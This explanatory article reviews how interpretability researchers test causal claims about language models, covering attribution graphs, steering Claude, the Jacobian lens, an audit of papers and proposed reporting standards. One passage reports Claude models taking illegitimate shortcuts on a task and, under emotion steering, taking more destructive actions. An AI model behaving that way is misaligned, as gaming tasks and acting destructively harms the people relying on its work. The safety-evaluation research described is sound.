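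Two other choices made successes more likely. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect. They also kept the attention weights frozen. If feature A activates B, and B activates C, then suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B as predicted, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights from A to B. Only the effect on C, or on the model's answer, is a real test. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the answer.

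Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same changes to the original and replacement models, the resulting changes in activations were similar in direction one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about neighbouring steps than about long chains.

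Some individual predictions also failed. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6" in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 + 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

The researchers chose not to measure whether the simplified graphs were sufficient for the behaviour, because the graphs leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem". They found similar addition features in the 18-layer model, which is some evidence that these features persist across models. They did not test whether the Dallas mechanism would reappear if Anthropic trained Claude again.

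Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Frozen attention causes some of the failures. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. When another prompt disguised a request for malicious software, almost all the nodes for the request were unexplained error. Very narrow features can also hide a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve, so a researcher who tested persistence one feature at a time could miss a mechanism that the prompts share.

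Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that outsiders can use to make attribution graphs for popular models with public weights.

### Interventions on Claude in 2026

For one newer method, Anthropic researchers trained one model to turn an activation into a description in ordinary language and another to turn the description back into an activation. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an online article, describes an experiment in which a user asked Claude for an odd number. Claude always gave an odd number without further instructions, but almost always gave an even number when a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) offered a reward for even numbers. The method described an activation at the end of that prompt as containing the information that even numbers would earn a reward.

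The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" throughout the description. They then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the original activation h:

h′ = h + c[R(edited) − R(original)]

Here R is the model that turns text into activations and c is the strength of the intervention. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels any errors they share. After this change at a single token, Claude gave an odd number.

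The answer changed as predicted, and the run without the system prompt is a useful control. But that control shows that Claude also chooses an odd number when it has no information about rewards, so an intervention that merely disrupted this information could have had the same effect. An edit that offered a reward for multiples of seven would be a better test of substitutability, because disruption alone would rarely produce a multiple of seven. A single successful edit also does not test sufficiency or persistence.

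In July 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. Barez and colleagues explain that it relies on the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

whose entries measure how much a small change in each number of the running vector at layer ℓ changes each number in the final running vector. The average covers many prompts, and includes effects on later positions in the text. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and comparing the result with the vector for each word gives a ranked list of words. Because J_ℓ is an average, a high rank shows what the activation tends to promote, and an intervention is still necessary to show what it does on a particular prompt.

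The team therefore removed the representations that the lens had identified. Apolo, a technology company, reports on its blog that this destroyed the model's flexible reasoning but not its ability to write fluent text. The experiment tests whether the representations are necessary for flexible reasoning and gives some evidence that their role is specific to it. However, it is only half of a double dissociation, so reasoning may just be easier to disrupt than fluent writing.

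Limited evidence also suggests that the method carries over to other models, although the same intervention does not always have the same effect. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, has made the lens available for models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. Its developers noticed that swapping one concept for another easily overshot in smaller models, so they had to intervene on fewer layers to get the desired result.

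Anthropic has also used interventions in safety evaluations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts. Suppressing the direction for desperation reduced the model's use of illegitimate shortcuts on a task to almost zero. Anthropic later applied such directions to Claude Mythos Preview and reported the results in its system card, which describes the model's capabilities and risks. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online guide to the card, strengthening positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while strengthening negative emotions or rigour did the opposite.

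The opposite effects are a useful control, because general damage would probably push behaviour the same way each time. They show that the directions can influence the model's actions, but strengthening a direction doesn't test whether it is necessary or sufficient.

Most interpretability evidence in system cards is less direct. In a study on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic gave an AI agent the output of several interpretability tools and asked it to judge claims that some part of a prompt causes a behaviour. The output usually described both the part of the prompt and the behaviour but rarely indicated that one caused the other, so the agent had to guess this from correlations. The tools helped in some cases, but in others they missed the relevant information or misled the agent.

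### An audit of published papers

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must be true for an experiment's result to establish a causal claim. They list three for activation patching: the proposed circuit includes every relevant pathway, patching doesn't activate a pathway that is normally inactive, and the chosen measure captures the behaviour of interest. A large patching effect does not show that any of these is true.

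One coder assessed the main text of ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers supported a causal claim with a validation score, such as faithfulness or interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), without separately stating the assumptions, and three more did so in part. The other two, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were about how such evidence can mislead.

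Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers using only their abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. They again report that none had a section on assumptions, but this result means little because abstracts don't show which sections a paper contains. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

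The coders often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same answer for 57% of papers, when chance alone would have produced about 42%. Cohen's kappa, the standard measure of agreement, expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

κ = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Lin and Liu argue that the low figure supports their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognise. Unclear assumptions may partly explain the low agreement, but abstracts also give coders little information.

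Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so their counts do not estimate how common the problem is in the field. Some of their coding also seems harsh. Lin and Liu record no test by Wang and colleagues that could have refuted the assumptions behind the indirect-object circuit. But Wang and colleagues did test one of those assumptions, without calling it an assumption, when they checked whether the circuit had left out important parts. They also published the cases in which the circuit failed this completeness test. The audit is better evidence that papers rarely list their assumptions in one place than that researchers never test them.

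### Standards for reporting

Lin and Liu propose a rule modelled on economics, where authors normally state the assumptions behind a causal claim so that others can dispute them. A paper would have to:

- state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
- name the strategy that supports the claim;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
- test each main assumption, show how much the result depends on it, or state what would count against it;
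- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption were false.

For the Dallas experiment, one assumption would be that the "California" features work through the model's usual route to a state capital. If that is false, the swap shows only that the features can control the answer. Lindsey and colleagues already meet part of the rule by calling their graphs hypotheses and discussing the possibility that the replacement model uses steps that Claude doesn't. To meet the rest, they would need to add a numbered list of assumptions and a test for each main one, such as repeating the swap with activations in their normal range.

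Some researchers may object that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need such formalities. Lin and Liu reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. A researcher who takes this view could report that an intervention controls the model without making any claim about the model's normal mechanism. Lin and Liu also accept that authors could fill the new section with standard phrases, and want reviewers to look for real tests.

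Hu and colleagues propose five principles for drawing conclusions about mechanisms, and a preliminary one about measurement. They base several of them on neuroscience experiments. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden intervention had disturbed other regions that the song depends on. A network can't recover in the same way, because its weights don't change after an ablation, but a sudden change to one component can similarly disturb later ones. A failure in the behaviour is therefore not enough to identify what the component does.

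While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons in the motor cortex on both sides of its brain are active. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. This suggested that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side would not have revealed.

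Testing the two routes to "Austin" takes the same kind of experiment. The table shows what each of the six principles would require for the Dallas case.

| Principle | Test for the Dallas case |
|---|---|
| Results depend on the measurement | Repeat the interventions at other strengths and layers, and let attention respond |
| The choice of component is a hypothesis | Check whether information about Texas also reaches the answer through the unexplained error |
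| Information may be present but unused | Change the "Texas" features and see whether later steps change, as Lindsey and colleagues did |
| An effect does not reveal a role | Ask about the state's largest city, using the same "California" features |
| Separate roles do not reveal the organisation | Suppress the two-step route and the shortcut, first separately and then together |
| Look for what stays the same | Repeat the test with other wordings, other states and a retrained transcoder |

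Hu and colleagues don't expect every study to do all of this. Their principles are more useful for planning experiments than Lin and Liu's rule, which mainly governs how researchers report them.

Vilas and colleagues had already proposed an "inner interpretability framework" in 2024, based on lessons from cognitive neuroscience. Hu and colleagues describe it as high-level and conceptual, and argue that the field still lacks a general logic for drawing claims about mechanisms from results. In the Dallas case, the framework would guide how researchers combine the separate interventions into an overall explanation, while the principles of Hu and colleagues are more directly useful for choosing the next experiment.

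Barez and colleagues offer the most detailed set of measurements. They want researchers to assess whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, how stable it is, whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether the explanation helps people. They define the specificity of components S for a behaviour B as

specificity = |effect of S on B| / sum of |effects of S on B and on the control behaviours|

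If suppressing the "Texas" features lowers the score for "Austin" by 4 and changes the scores on three unrelated questions by 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the specificity is 4 / (4 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.67. Barez and colleagues also call for tests of necessity and sufficiency to include comparisons with random groups of components of the same size.

### The cost of testing large models

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a full evaluation is expensive and may be impossible for large studies. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for a Gemma model with 9 billion weights takes about 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 3,844 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Testing whether its features are stable requires training at least one other transcoder. Retraining the language model itself takes far more computation, and studies of whether explanations help people require many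 hours of human work.

However, many controls need only extra runs of the finished model. A run takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so 10,000 runs on a 20-token prompt take about

2 × (9 × 10⁹) × 20 × 10,000 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations

Training the transcoder takes nearly two million times as many. Even if calculating the features made each run use ten times as much compute, the controls would add almost nothing to the total.

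Resampling is one such control. Instead of giving the "Texas" features negative values, a researcher can give them the values they have on other prompts. Most of these values will be zero, so resampling is close to switching the features off, and each feature takes a value that it also has in ordinary runs. If the model still answers "Austin", the claim of necessity is doubtful, or the group is missing some of the features that matter. Researchers can also apply the original intervention, at the same strength, to random groups of active features, and publish the results for every range of layers they tried.

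The objection that intervention tests take too much compute is therefore strongest for testing persistence across training runs and for searching through every combination of features. It is much weaker for basic tests of necessity and substitutability on short prompts. Tests on long tasks fall in between, because an agent may produce many thousands of tokens and each extra run takes as much compute as the task itself.
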